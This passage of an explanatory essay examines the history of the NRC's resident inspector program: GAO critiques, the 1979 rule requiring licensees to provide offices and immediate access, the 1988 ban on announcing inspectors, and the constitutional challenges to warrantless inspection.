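After that accident, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, reconsidered 24-hour coverage and still found it unnecessary in *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). It reasoned that a resident's job in an accident was to tell the NRC what was happening, which one person could do, and that an off-duty resident would usually be only minutes away. GAO said its conclusion could change if the NRC gave inspectors an active role in controlling accidents.

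### The four claimed benefits

Volgenau expected that, with a greater presence on site, the NRC would know more about conditions at each plant, depend less on the company's records, be more confident that the company's management controls worked, and respond better to incidents.

An inspector who is at a plant every day naturally comes to know it better, but has a narrower view. The staff warned that an inspector who stayed at one site might not gain the experience that comes from seeing several, and would miss the daily contact with colleagues that regional inspectors had.

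Residents could reduce the NRC's dependence on records by watching a job themselves and then comparing what they saw with what the company wrote down. Hendrie (1978), then the NRC's chairman, explained in a letter responding to GAO that if the records of work inspectors have witnessed prove accurate, they have more reason to trust the records of work that nobody from the NRC saw. The inference is reasonable, though a company may keep better records of a job when an inspector is watching it.

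Some of this benefit would have come from the special teams. A resident can watch a company X-ray a weld, for example, but a team with its own equipment can X-ray it again and compare the results. Every alternative in the study that added such teams to the regional program also moved inspectors closer to the plants, so the Commissioners could not see how much the teams would have achieved on their own.

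The claim about management controls is harder to assess. Regional inspectors judged a company's quality assurance system largely from its documents, while a resident could see whether workers followed the procedures when they were busy or behind schedule. A resident would therefore give the NRC a better test of how the system worked in practice, but only at the plant. The staff relied mainly on the appraisal teams to review decisions made at the company's headquarters.

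Faster response to incidents is the least speculative of the four benefits, though it would not necessarily prevent them. A regional inspector might have to travel for hours, while a resident would already be at the plant or living nearby and would know its layout.

### The risk to objectivity

The staff judged the alternatives by five criteria: the inspectors' competence, their opportunity to see important work, their freedom to pursue problems, their objectivity, and the program's effect on the company's behavior. The option they recommended, alternative 3, ranked last on objectivity. Volgenau told the Commissioners that it carried the "greatest possibility" of a loss of objectivity.

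A resident inspector might grow close to the plant's staff, or might be drawn into the company's internal decisions and then have to inspect the results of his or her own advice. Regional inspectors ran little risk of either because they went back to an office full of NRC colleagues.

Alternative 4 would have reduced the danger by putting a group of inspectors at each operating site who could talk to and check one another. Alternative 3 would have provided 133 residents for 117 sites, so at least 101 sites would have had only one. The staff did not consider the intermediate option of two residents at every operating plant, which is the minimum today.

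They proposed several safeguards instead. The NRC would investigate candidates' backgrounds, set clear standards of conduct, and offer a career attractive enough that residents would have less reason to seek the company's favor. Regional inspectors and special teams would check the residents' work. The NRC would also transfer residents periodically, or sooner if it found that one had lost objectivity.

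These measures addressed the right problem, but in 1977 the staff had no evidence that they would be enough. The trial was little reassurance, because neither of its inspectors had worked full time at one plant.

### How strong was the evidence?

GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Needs To Aggressively Monitor and Independently Evaluate* (September 1978) came out after the Commissioners had made their decision, and it provided outside evidence on how the old system worked at plants under construction. GAO found that inspectors did little independent testing, relied heavily on the utilities' assessments of themselves, spent little time watching work and did not routinely talk to the people building the plants. Of the 45 items it reviewed from inspection reports, GAO found 31 deficient, for reasons such as inadequate investigation or acceptance of a company's inadequate repair.

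These findings support the staff's diagnosis, and they come from an agency with no stake in the resident program. They give less support to the remedy of putting an inspector at the site full time. A full-time inspector could observe more and talk with workers more often, but could still write a vague report or close a problem before the company had fixed it. GAO also looked only at construction and parts suppliers, so its figures do not show how well the NRC inspected operating reactors.

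Hendrie agreed with the main point of the criticism and offered the resident program as a large part of the answer. He wrote that at construction sites with two reactors, having a resident would raise annual inspection time from about 430 hours per reactor to about 780. The 780 is exactly half of 1,560, the hours the 1977 study expected a resident to be at the plant. The NRC thus seems to have counted every hour a resident was at the plant as inspection, which overstates the improvement.

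Residents also reached construction sites more slowly than the staff had wanted. The NRC did not get all the money it had requested for 1979, and Hendrie said it would therefore station residents at construction sites only for the last three years of building. Much of a plant's concrete and piping could be in place by then, so the NRC would still depend on visiting inspectors and the company's records to check the early work.

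GAO was blunter about the 1977 study in its 1979 review, calling the criteria behind the recommendation "very subjective" and noting that the NRC had no definitive way to measure how effective inspection was. GAO's auditors had to rely on subjective evidence for the same reason, but they concluded that residents and regional inspectors together should improve safety.

The NRC staff had planned ten hours a week of temporary clerical help for each resident, but in an NRC survey that GAO cites, the first residents reported spending an average of 20% to 25% of their time on clerical work. Some spent about 15% of their time collecting mail from a distant post office, because the NRC feared that a utility might tamper with mail sent to the plant. GAO also found that the NRC was assigning residents routine record reviews, although it had created their jobs largely to increase direct observation.

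The evidence showed that the old system had a problem and that stationing inspectors near plants was practical. It did not show how much more the NRC would learn from full-time residents, or whether reactors would be safer. The decision was still reasonable because Alternative 3 would raise the inspection budget by about 30%, the NRC could withdraw the residents if they proved ineffective, and the staff promised to reevaluate the program within 18 months.

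The NRC might have been able to test some of its claims about the program by comparing the first eight sites with similar ones that had no resident inspector. Volgenau (1977), in *Resident Inspection Program*, reported that the eight sites covered every region, included plants in construction, testing and operation, and ranged from few apparent problems to many. The comparison would have required clear measures of success, which GAO found the NRC still lacked in late 1979. It would also have taken time, and after Three Mile Island the agency was under pressure to expand the program quickly.

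In the 1977 plan, the staff assumed that the government would pay for the residents' offices, at an estimated $14,300 a year per site for a leased trailer, utilities, telephones and equipment. They also warned that the NRC might have to change its regulations to give inspectors free and unaccompanied access to the plants. In 1979 the NRC issued a rule covering both office space and access, which required licensees to provide the offices.

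## Why must the plant provide the office, immediate entry and no warning?

The rent-free office and the right of immediate entry come from one rulemaking, which the NRC began in May 1978 and finished in August 1979. The agency added the no-warning rule in October 1988. Most of the companies that commented on each proposal objected to it.

### The proposal of May 1978

The NRC's *Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (1978), published in the Federal Register on May 9, proposed that an office inside the plant's office complex be at least 250 square feet. If the company provided a trailer or other separate structure instead, the minimum would be 300 square feet, and the company would have to add toilets and any necessary emergency alarms. The NRC could ask for up to the same amount of space again for each additional resident inspector.

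The proposal also required the plant to give "immediate access" to resident inspectors and others likely to inspect it, once they had identified themselves and complied with its access controls. The plant could limit access only as far as the inspector's own safety required.

The NRC justified the entry provision by saying that inspectors needed to conduct "unfettered reviews of work in progress". It gave almost no reason for the office beyond calling it necessary for the resident program. But a resident needs somewhere to read records, write reports and talk to workers in private, and an inspector with an office in town would spend less of the day at the plant.

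### The 26 comments

The NRC allowed 45 days for comment and received 26 responses. A year later John Davis, the acting director of the inspection office, sent the Commissioners a final version for approval. His staff paper, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70* (Davis, 1979, SECY-79-327), counted ten respondents who objected to providing free space, sixteen who thought the space excessive or arbitrary, and eight with concerns about access. Some respondents raised more than one objection.

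| Objection or request | NRC's reply | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The NRC should pay for the space | The duty is lawful, and no different from other safety expenses | None |
| The space requirement is excessive or arbitrary | The office should match others at the site | The fixed minimum became a guide |
| The access provision is too broad or unclear | Inspectors should have the access that employees have | Access became "equivalent" to a regular employee's |
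| Residents will burden the plant without making it safer | The 1977 study had already considered this | None |
| The NRC has not published an analysis of costs and benefits | The 1977 study is enough | None |
| Inspectors should have only limited access to proprietary information | The law already obliges them to keep it confidential | None |
| Companies should be able to see inspectors' security files | The NRC's own screening is enough | None |
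| Residents should escort visiting inspectors | They may, but escorting should not become a burden | None |

The 26 responses represent fewer than 26 independent opinions. Georgia Power and two law firms made the same points as Wisconsin Electric, another law firm passed on a letter from Rochester Gas & Electric, and General Atomics wrote twice. The number of complaints about office size is therefore a poor measure of how many plants would have had trouble finding the room.

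Only two respondents clearly supported the proposal. Rhode Island thought resident inspectors would help state authorities do their own work and would improve communication with the NRC. The Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power wanted the NRC to go further by placing three inspectors at each site and giving them authority to shut the plant down over a safety problem.

Davis replied that the NRC would consider the three-person team, but he did not respond to the request for shutdown authority. That authority would have fitted badly with the NRC's principle that the licensee is responsible for safety, because an inspector who could stop the reactor would share responsibility for every decision to keep it running.

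Baltimore Gas and Electric objected to the program itself. It argued that residents would duplicate the work of its quality assurance department. It also disputed each benefit the NRC expected, saying that residents would not greatly increase direct observation, be more available in an emergency or make unannounced inspections easier.

The complaint about duplication has some merit, since a company's own quality department also watches work and checks records. But that department reports to the company's managers, and the NRC needed a way to tell whether the department was doing its job. Davis did not make this argument, but referred the Commissioners to the 1977 study and wrote that the staff "remains convinced" of the program's value.

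The accident at Three Mile Island happened six weeks before Davis replied, which made the company's doubt about emergencies harder to sustain. That plant was not among the 20 power plants he listed as having a resident inspector. Neither his paper nor the final notice mentions the accident, and the staff's draft already contained the main provisions before it happened.

### Who should pay for the office

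Several companies objected mainly to providing the space for free. Carolina Power & Light wanted its annual inspection fees to reflect the rent it would otherwise have charged. The law firm Conner, Moore & Corber proposed a credit against license fees. Westinghouse's fuel division argued that requiring free space amounted to charging a fee for inspection, which Congress would have to authorize. Others, including Florida Power & Light, argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

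After these comments, the NRC's lawyers reexamined their earlier opinion and again concluded that the duty was lawful. Davis also rejected any change to the fees, reasoning that providing an office was "in essence no different" from the other things a licensee must spend money on for public health and safety.

A reactor licensee pays for a lot of equipment that it might not have chosen to buy, such as radiation monitors, fences and backup generators, and the government does not reimburse it. If Congress can make safety a condition of running a reactor, a company cannot expect a refund for each thing that safety requires. An office that costs a few thousand dollars a year adds little to these expenses.

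But the office differs from a backup generator, which a company owns and uses to protect the plant. The company gives up the office for the exclusive use of a government agency, and the office contributes to safety only through the inspector's work. Westinghouse therefore had a point in treating the space as a contribution to the cost of inspection. Davis's principle also has no obvious limit on which expenses it covers, since the inspector's salary furthers public safety too.

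The final rule did set a limit in practice, since the NRC has to furnish and equip the room itself. This division makes sense because the NRC can buy furniture anywhere, but only the licensee can provide a room on its site. Without a duty to provide one, the licensee could refuse or set its own price. This explains why the licensee must supply the space, but not why it must do so for free.

The NRC never published an estimate of what the rule would cost licensees. Davis treated the 1977 study as the analysis of costs and benefits, but the staff had assumed in that study that the government would pay for the offices. The study therefore could not show whether transferring the cost to licensees was reasonable.

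The cost was small. The 1977 estimate of $14,300 a year per site comes to about $1.7 million a year for all 117 expected sites. The licensees' share was lower, because the estimate included telephones and equipment that the NRC ended up providing. A proper analysis would probably not have changed the decision, though plants with no spare room might have received more attention.

### Was the duty "not unique"?

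The NRC's other defense, in both the proposal and the final notice, was that the requirement was "not unique", because other federal departments and agencies had continuous inspection programs and made companies provide facilities for the inspectors. The NRC did not name any of these departments or agencies. In the first comment it logged, a man who identified himself as a taxpayer rejected this argument.

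The best example is the Department of Agriculture's rule for meat inspectors, 9 CFR 307.1, which was already in force. It requires federally inspected slaughterhouses and meat-processing plants to provide rent-free office space for the inspectors' exclusive official use. The company must supply light, heat and cleaning, and an inspection supervisor must approve the space. The NRC's terms are so close to these that the agency may well have worked from them.

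The meat rule is more demanding than the NRC's in some ways, because the company must also furnish the office, provide lockers and launder the inspectors' outer work clothes. But the department can excuse a small establishment that needs less than one full-time inspector if there are adequate facilities nearby. The NRC's rule has no such exception, although the agency can achieve the same result by not asking for an office.

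The NRC was therefore right that the duty had a precedent. But a meat company depends on its inspectors in a way a reactor licensee does not. Federal inspectors examine animals before and after slaughter, and the company cannot sell the meat across state lines without the federal mark of inspection. Without an inspector, the slaughter line stops, so the company has a strong interest in giving the inspector somewhere to work.

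Commercial reactors had run for about twenty years without resident inspectors. Residents do not approve electricity for sale and, as the 1977 study made clear, would not inspect continuously either. The meat rule shows that the government had imposed a duty of this kind before, but it is weaker support for imposing the duty on a company that gets no immediate commercial benefit from having an inspector.

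### The size of the office

The most common complaint was that the NRC had asked for more room than companies gave their own senior staff. Commonwealth Edison wrote that 250 square feet was more than many of its department heads had, and recommended 140 square feet if there had to be a minimum. It also objected to multiplying the figure by the number of inspectors. Omaha Public Power District reported that the manager of its Fort Calhoun plant had less space than the inspector would get. Offshore Power Systems gave its professional engineers 150 square feet.

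Some sites had more practical problems. Yankee Atomic's plant had no office as large as 250 square feet and little land for a trailer. Public Service Indiana warned that a trailer with its own toilets could be difficult to install early in construction. Offshore Power Systems, which planned to manufacture floating nuclear plants, asked whether the rule would apply to a factory like its own.

The comparison with a manager's office was a little unfair, since the inspector would share the space with a secretary and visiting staff. An area of 250 square feet divided among three people is about 83 square feet each. But the NRC had not shown that every site needed the same amount of space, or explained why a trailer should be 50 square feet larger than an office.

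The NRC dropped both minimums in the final rule, printed in the Federal Register (1979) on August 16. The rule kept 250 square feet only as a suggestion and made the site's other offices the standard for the inspectors' space. The NRC also removed the formula for additional inspectors and the requirement for toilets and alarms in trailers.

This was the largest concession in the rulemaking, and it came close to the qualitative standard that Rochester Gas & Electric had requested to suit different sites. It gave the companies flexibility, but the NRC still had to approve the space, and without a fixed number of square feet they could not be certain that it would. Commonwealth Edison could now offer 140 square feet and argue that this matched its department heads' offices, but the director of the inspection office could still decide that three people would not fit.

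### Entry on the same terms as an employee

The comments on access were less hostile. Wisconsin Electric accepted that a resident should be treated like an employee, but objected to giving the NRC a "blanket" right to name any number of other people for immediate and unlimited access. Conner, Moore & Corber wanted inspectors to follow the same security requirements as plant employees. General Atomics warned that it could be dangerous for inspectors to move around a facility without escorts or controls.

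Rochester Gas & Electric proposed a much larger restriction, which the NRC did not adopt. Under it, a plant could have refused to admit an inspector when the employees who could deal with the purpose of the visit were unavailable. This would have let plants refuse many night and weekend visits, because the specialists an inspector might want to question usually work during the day.

Instead, the NRC added that access would be "equivalent" to that of regular plant employees. This met the request for equal treatment by making clear that inspectors had to follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. But the NRC also deleted the sentence that let a plant limit access for the inspector's safety. A company could no longer keep an inspector out of a room as too dangerous if it sent its own employees in under the same conditions.

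Wisconsin Electric later complained that the final rule had also dropped a sentence about establishing the purpose and scope of an inspection, but the proposal published in May 1978 contains no such sentence. The company's complaint that the NRC had added the word "unfettered" was better founded, and someone inside the agency had anticipated it.

Al Kenneke, the acting director of the NRC's Office of Policy Evaluation, reviewed the draft on March 26, 1979. In a memo attached to Davis's paper, he noted that "immediate access" had become "immediate unfettered access", apparently to make clear that inspectors could go without an escort. He warned that some readers might see this as a substantive change, so the Federal Register notice should explain it.

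The inspection staff replied that only the wording had changed. They said "unfettered access" meant much the same as the "unfettered reviews" in the original proposal, because inspectors begin reviewing a plant's activities as soon as they enter. The final notice explains the comparison with employees but not the added word. A sentence about escorts might have prevented the later dispute with Wisconsin Electric.

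Kenneke also noticed that the draft gave access to "the assigned inspector", which a plant with two residents might have read as meaning only one of them. At his suggestion, the NRC changed the wording to cover any resident assigned to the site.

In the final notice, the NRC partly answered Wisconsin Electric's objection to a blanket right as it applied to visiting inspectors. It explained that inspectors "likely to inspect" a plant are those it expects to carry out several inspections there in a given year. This definition is in the explanation accompanying the rule, not in the rule itself, so it helps to interpret the words but binds the agency less firmly.

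### The requests the NRC refused

United Nuclear, a fuel company, argued that inspectors should not have free, unescorted access where they might see proprietary information. The NRC called such a restriction inappropriate. The law requires federal employees to protect confidential business information, and the agency checked every inspection report for it before publishing the report.

This answer covers an inspector who might publish a trade secret, but not one who loses a document or remembers a useful process after leaving government. Those risks are real, but restricting access to reduce them would have hindered inspections. A company could have labeled the records of a troubled process proprietary, and the inspector would have had to dispute the label before checking for a safety problem. The NRC instead let inspectors see everything related to the license and controlled what they disclosed.

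Wisconsin Electric also asked to review each inspector's personal history and background investigation, to make sure that they met the plant's security standards. The request had some basis, because the company was responsible for keeping saboteurs out and had to screen its own employees, yet it would have to admit a resident on the NRC's word.

The NRC replied that its existing practices ensured that residents had the right qualifications, training and security clearance. It did not explain why companies should not see the files, but a company could use debts, illnesses or past misconduct recorded in them to put pressure on its inspector. A company that could reject an inspector over such details would also have some control over who inspected it.

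Several companies wanted residents to escort visiting NRC staff, so that plant employees would not have to. Davis agreed that residents could do this but would not put it in the rule, because he did not want it to take up their time. The secretaries were a smaller concern. They would pass an NRC security check and would not need to enter the plant's vital areas.

### What prompted the no-warning rule

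By 1987 the NRC had decided that immediate entry was not enough if plant staff could warn one another. Approval to begin a rulemaking came on August 11 of that year, according to an index in the NRC's document library, *Forwards draft documents re proposed policy statement & proposed rule change* (2024). The Commissioners did not object to the draft, and the NRC published it on March 18, 1988, with one month for comment.

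The NRC wanted its inspectors to see work as people normally did it. The NRC's regulatory agenda for later that year describes the aim as letting an inspector with a site badge observe activities without the staff having "advance notice of the inspection". In *Proposed Rule*, a comment written for twelve reactor operators, the lawyer Jay Silberg (1988) says that the NRC justified the proposal by citing cases in which employees had compromised unannounced inspections by telling others that an inspector was there.

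It is unclear how often this happened. *Proposed NRC Rulemaking on Notification of Inspector Visits* (Preston, 1988), a comment from the New Jersey utility PSE&G, quotes the NRC on past incidents "at several facilities". Silberg complained that the agency had not described the circumstances well enough for anyone to judge what response was needed. That was a fair criticism, because an occasional remark between colleagues would not need the same remedy as systematic warnings over the plant's loudspeakers.

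There is better evidence that people work differently when they know an inspector is watching. In an email quoted by Power Magazine, an NRC inspector described watching a maintenance worker test one of four instrument channels. The worker remarked that the test would take much longer because the NRC was there. That channel took two and a half hours, while the other three together took two hours. A no-warning rule could not have prevented this, since the worker could see the inspector and the rule can only keep people from changing things before an inspector arrives.

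### The industry's objections in 1988

PSE&G argued that the new paragraph would be redundant because the NRC already had a right of immediate access. This was its weakest argument, because a guard could have admitted an inspector at once and then warned the whole plant without breaking the 1979 rule.

The companies had a stronger objection to the word "ensure", which they said would make a company answer for remarks it could not realistically prevent. PSE&G pointed out that a plant has a large staff who talk to one another all day, and that it could not monitor every conversation. Silberg doubted that any training program could stop a contractor's employee from mentioning that he had seen an inspector.

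Silberg also gave examples of ordinary conduct that the proposal would prohibit. If a resident telephoned the gate to ask whether a colleague from the regional office had arrived, the guard could not answer truthfully without breaking the rule. An employee collecting a document for an inspector could not tell a coworker whom it was for. Security computers that recorded who was inside the plant might also reveal the inspector's presence to anyone who could see the record.

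These examples show that the wording was broad, but some are easier to resolve than Silberg suggested. The proposal allowed communication at an inspector's request, so the inspector could let the employee explain who wanted the document. The security record is harder to resolve, because the company must be able to account for everyone on the site in an accident, including inspectors, and the paragraph has no exception for emergencies. The NRC seems very unlikely to penalize a company for looking for a missing inspector during an evacuation, but under the text that depends on the agency's judgment.

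Wisconsin Public Service Corporation's *Announcement of Inspectors* (1988) raised a concern about inspectors' safety. Conditions in a plant change, and the company feared it could be liable if an inspector unfamiliar with the site were hurt before anyone could warn him or her of a hazard. The concern is reasonable for a first visit, but the rule does not excuse inspectors from the plant's safety controls, and they can ask for advice about a radiation area if they need it.

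The same company thought that the NRC should make such unannounced visits only when it reasonably suspected intentional violations with a direct effect on public health and safety. Under that limit, the NRC would need evidence of wrongdoing before it could see a plant in its normal state. A guard asked to stay silent would also know that the agency suspected something. A routine ban avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on suspicion.

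Silberg proposed four narrower limits in case the NRC went ahead:

- The ban would cover only deliberate announcements across all or much of the plant.
- It would apply only to a person whom the inspector had clearly told to keep quiet.
- It would exclude one-on-one conversations.
- It would last only for a reasonable time.

The exemption for one-on-one conversations would have defeated the rule, because it would have allowed a warning call from the gate to the control room. Requiring the inspector to ask for silence was more workable, but the protection would have failed whenever the inspector forgot or word spread before the request. The NRC would have lost little from a time limit, because surprise is less valuable once the inspector has walked through the plant.

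Some opponents conceded that the NRC had a genuine concern. Thomas (1988), writing in *Proposed Rule; Licensee Announcement of Inspectors* for the company that managed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, for example, did not think a rule was the right way to address it. Silberg and Wisconsin Public Service both feared that the ban would make relations between the NRC and the industry more adversarial. That would harm an agency that relies on companies to report their own problems, though the companies offered no evidence of how much.

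The NRC published the final rule on October 25, 1988. The codified text includes none of Silberg's four limits and keeps the word "ensure". The rule burdens companies heavily if the agency enforces every word, but less if it penalizes only deliberate or repeated warnings, where the rule is most justified.

### Why it covers only power reactors

The office and entry provisions apply to some fuel factories as well as reactors, but the 1988 ban applies only to power reactors, probably because that is where the NRC had seen the problem. The regulatory agenda's description of the proposal refers only to power reactor sites, and the official responsible for it worked in the agency's reactor office, which did not oversee fuel factories. A research reactor may also have so few staff that everyone notices an inspector anyway, although the agenda does not include this reason.

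None of this is a reason in principle to exclude fuel factories, and within four years NRC staff had drafted a separate proposal for safeguards inspections, which check that nuclear material is protected against theft and sabotage. The justification, recorded in Dwyer (1992), *Comments Previously Received from R. Fonner on Proposed Rulemaking*, was that a company can quickly cover up many security lapses once it learns of an inspector's arrival, for instance by posting a guard at a door that should have had one.

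By the same reasoning, a ban on warnings at a reactor helps inspectors see how people behave much more than it helps them see the condition of the equipment. A telephone call gives operators time to wake a sleeping colleague, close a fire door or find the procedure they should have been following, but not to replace a corroded pipe.

The staff later prepared a final version of the safeguards rule, according to the NRC's *Forwards final rule 10CFR73 & 74, "Licensees Announcements of Safeguards Insps"* (2024). It was meant for the regulations on physical protection and nuclear material accounting, not the general inspection rule. That rule, in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.70.55 Inspections*, still ends with the right of immediate entry and does not forbid a guard at a fuel factory from calling ahead.

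## Is it constitutional to enter without a warrant and use an office without paying rent?

Florida Power & Light raised both constitutional objections in its comment of June 22, 1978. It argued that the access rule violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and that the requirement to provide a free office violated the Fifth, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The NRC's answer on entry is strong and supported by court and agency decisions. Its answer on the office is weaker and apparently untested in court, but the government would lose much less if that answer were wrong.

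### How inspectors came to need warrants

The Supreme Court first required warrants for administrative searches, which check compliance with regulations, in two cases from 1967. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco tenant refused to let housing inspectors in, and in *See v. City of Seattle*, a business owner refused to open a locked warehouse to a fire inspector. The Court held that the cities could not punish the two men for insisting on a warrant, but it made these warrants easier to get than warrants for criminal searches. An inspector must have reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect, such as the time since the last visit, but does not need evidence of a violation at a particular address.

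The Court soon made an exception for heavily regulated trades. In *Colonnade Catering v. United States* (1970), it accepted that Congress could authorize liquor inspections without warrants, but ruled for the caterer because federal agents had broken a lock when the law provided only a fine for refusing entry. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), it upheld the warrantless search of a gun dealer's storeroom, reasoning that anyone who goes into that business knows that inspectors will come and what they will be looking for.

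On May 23, 1978, two weeks after the NRC published its proposal, the U.S. Supreme Court issued a decision that worried the nuclear industry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's*, an Idaho electrical and plumbing contractor had turned away a federal workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The law let inspectors into almost any workplace, and the government argued that all of these workplaces fell under the exception that allows warrantless inspections of regulated trades. The Court disagreed and required a warrant, objecting that the law gave inspectors almost unlimited discretion over when and whom to search. Florida Power & Light cited the decision within a month.

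Davis replied to the Commissioners that licensees had consented to inspection in advance, and that *Barlow's* did not apply because NRC inspections fell under the exception for "pervasively regulated businesses". These arguments have different weaknesses, though they are often treated as one.

### Did licensees consent in advance?

According to Davis, companies had consented to "lawful inspections" under 10 CFR 50.70 by taking a license. This is circular, because that consent covers an inspection without a warrant only if such an inspection is lawful, which is what Florida Power & Light was asking.

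A license also differs from ordinary consent. Someone who agrees to a search can usually withdraw consent partway through, but a reactor licensee can withdraw only by giving up its license, and with it the use of a very expensive plant. Companies that already held licenses in 1978 had accepted a general duty to permit inspection, but not a duty to provide immediate access or a rent-free office. The NRC's best response is that Section 187 of the Atomic Energy Act makes every license subject to later changes in the regulations, so these companies had accepted that their duties could grow.

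*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is evidence that a license is not enough by itself to justify inspecting a business without a warrant. Los Angeles required hotels to have licenses, but the U.S. Supreme Court still struck down a city ordinance that made them show their guest registers to the police on demand. If a license were enough, a government could avoid the Fourth Amendment by licensing more businesses.

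In *Barlow's*, the Court used consent to explain why heavy regulation matters, not as a separate ground for inspecting without a warrant. It quoted a remark from a 1973 decision that a business owner in a regulated industry "in effect consents" to the restrictions. Florida Power & Light had cited the page containing that remark, presumably to argue that the remark did not reach so far. On this reading of *Barlow's*, the NRC's argument from consent succeeds only if its argument from regulation does.

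### Is nuclear power pervasively regulated?

The NRC had already won this point before its own judges when Davis wrote. In March 1978, its investigators went to Union Electric's Callaway plant, then under construction in Missouri, to find out whether the contractor, Daniel Construction, had fired a worker for reporting unsafe work to the NRC. Daniel refused to let them see its records.

The NRC's *Order to Show Cause Why Construction Permits Should Not Be Suspended* describes the dispute that followed. The agency told Union Electric to explain why it should keep its construction permits while it and its contractors were refusing an inspection. In February 1979 the Appeal Board, which reviewed decisions by the NRC's licensing judges, held that the investigators did not need a warrant and that the NRC could suspend the permits until the investigators got access.

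The investigators at Callaway relied on 10 CFR 50.70 itself, along with Sections 161(c) and 161(o) of the Act. The case also shows how the NRC can get access to a contractor's files, which 50.70 does not clearly open to inspectors. The agency could not easily punish Daniel Construction, which held no license, but it could stop Union Electric from building until its contractor cooperated. Davis did not cite the decision, although it was less than three months old and supported him.

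The NRC's Appeal Board applied the same reasoning to a much smaller company in 1979 (*In the Matter of Radiation Technology, Inc.*). Radiation Technology used radioactive cobalt to treat industrial materials in New Jersey. Inspectors arrived unannounced at about 7:30 one morning in October 1976, when the night shift was still working and senior managers were absent. The company's president, a physicist who had once worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, argued the case himself.

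The Board had "no doubt" that the exception applied. Companies had needed federal permission to use such material since 1946, and the regulations on it filled more than a hundred printed pages. The Board also refused to confine inspectors to office hours, because the hazards were not limited to those hours. The company wanted a right to accompany inspectors at all times, but the Board reasoned that this would let companies decide when inspections happened and would end surprise visits. The Board did not decide what would happen if inspectors demanded records that only an absent manager could produce.

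These rulings came from inside the agency whose powers were in dispute, so they carry less weight than a court's. The same case reached a federal court when the government sued to collect the company's $4,050 penalty. Judge Meanor (1981) also upheld the inspection, in *US Nuclear Reg. Com'n v. Radiation Tech., Inc*. The government argued that the plant manager had actually consented. The company answered that the employee was not part of its management, and that inspectors showing badges at 7:20 in the morning had in effect threatened him. Meanor did not settle that dispute or treat the license as consent, but found the inspection valid because of the regulatory scheme.

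Meanor relied heavily on *Donovan, Secretary of Labor v. Dewey et al* (1981), which the U.S. Supreme Court had decided seven weeks earlier. In that case, a Wisconsin quarry owner had stopped a mine inspection after about an hour and demanded a warrant. The Court held that no warrant was necessary because the mining law set detailed standards and required inspections at least twice a year at surface mines and four times a year at underground mines.

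The quarry owner had also argued that the exception covered only industries with a long history of regulation, and that quarries had come under federal rules only in 1966. The Court replied that this would lead to absurd results, because the government could never inspect a dangerous new industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. No nuclear company was involved in the case, so the remark does not bind other courts, but it shows that the justices were inclined to allow warrantless inspections of the nuclear industry.

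Judge Meanor's decision is good authority for inspecting companies that hold radioactive materials and somewhat weaker authority for the reactor rule, 10 CFR 50.70. He counted in the scheme's favor that the materials rule requires "reasonable times" for inspections and "reasonable notice" for records. The reactor rule has neither limit. He also conceded that NRC inspectors may have somewhat more discretion than mine inspectors.

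### The three conditions in New York v. Burger

Even when a business is closely regulated, a warrantless inspection is valid only if it meets three conditions. The Supreme Court set them in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts. The government must have a substantial interest behind its regulatory scheme. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to further that scheme. And the inspection program must be certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant, which means it must tell the owner what inspectors may do and limit the inspectors' discretion.

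The government plainly has a substantial interest in preventing a reactor accident. New York met the substantial-interest condition with its interest in reducing car theft. The interest is less obvious when the NRC inspects for antitrust purposes, which Section 161(o) and 10 CFR 50.70 also allow. A court that accepted warrantless safety inspections might still ask why the NRC needed to look for evidence of anticompetitive conduct without a warrant.

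Necessity is harder to show. Meanor reasoned that the violations in the New Jersey case were so short-lived and easy to conceal that the delay in getting a warrant could defeat the inspection. The NRC later adopted the no-warning rule for much the same reason. But a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company, as the Court pointed out in *Barlow's*, so an agency can get a warrant and still arrive unannounced.

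The frequency of inspections gives the NRC a better argument. A resident enters the plant on most working days and often does not know beforehand what will need attention. If the NRC had to get a warrant for each day's inspection, it would need hundreds a year for every site. A judge could instead issue one warrant for the whole year, but it would have to be so general that it would protect the company very little. This argument is weaker for old records than for watching work and checking equipment, because an inspector who wants last year's meeting minutes could usually wait for a judge, provided the company could not alter them in the meantime.

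On the last condition, 10 CFR 50.70 does some of what a warrant would do by specifying who may inspect and limiting them to matters related to the license. It also addresses half of the objection in *Barlow's*. Every operating plant has residents, so the NRC cannot assign them only to a company that an official dislikes.

The rule is weaker on the other half of that objection, which was about timing. The New York law in *Burger* restricted inspections to business hours, and the mining law in *Dewey* set a minimum number each year. Neither Section 161(o) nor 10 CFR 50.70 does either. The NRC sets out how much it inspects in a manual that it can change by itself. The Court also warned in *Colonnade* that the ordinary warrant rules apply where Congress authorizes inspections but makes no rules for conducting them. Congress made almost none in Section 161(o), so the NRC has to argue that its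 own regulations can supply them, as Meanor accepted.

The NRC's program probably still satisfies the condition. In Dewey, the Court was concerned about inspections so rare or unpredictable that an owner would have no real reason to expect one, and a company with two inspectors working on site does have reason to expect one. Limiting inspections to business hours would also mean little at a plant that runs all night. But this is the hardest condition for the program to meet, and it would have been the easiest if the Act had set a minimum inspection frequency, like the one for mines.

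### Does the short list in Patel leave nuclear power out?

The strongest recent authority against the NRC is Patel, a 5–4 Supreme Court decision. A Los Angeles hotel owner who refused to show the police a guest register faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The majority held that owners must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they can be penalized for refusing.

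The city argued that hotels were closely regulated, but the Court replied that it had recognized only four such industries, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2015) lists as liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Little thought the majority appeared to be narrowing the exception (*An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*).

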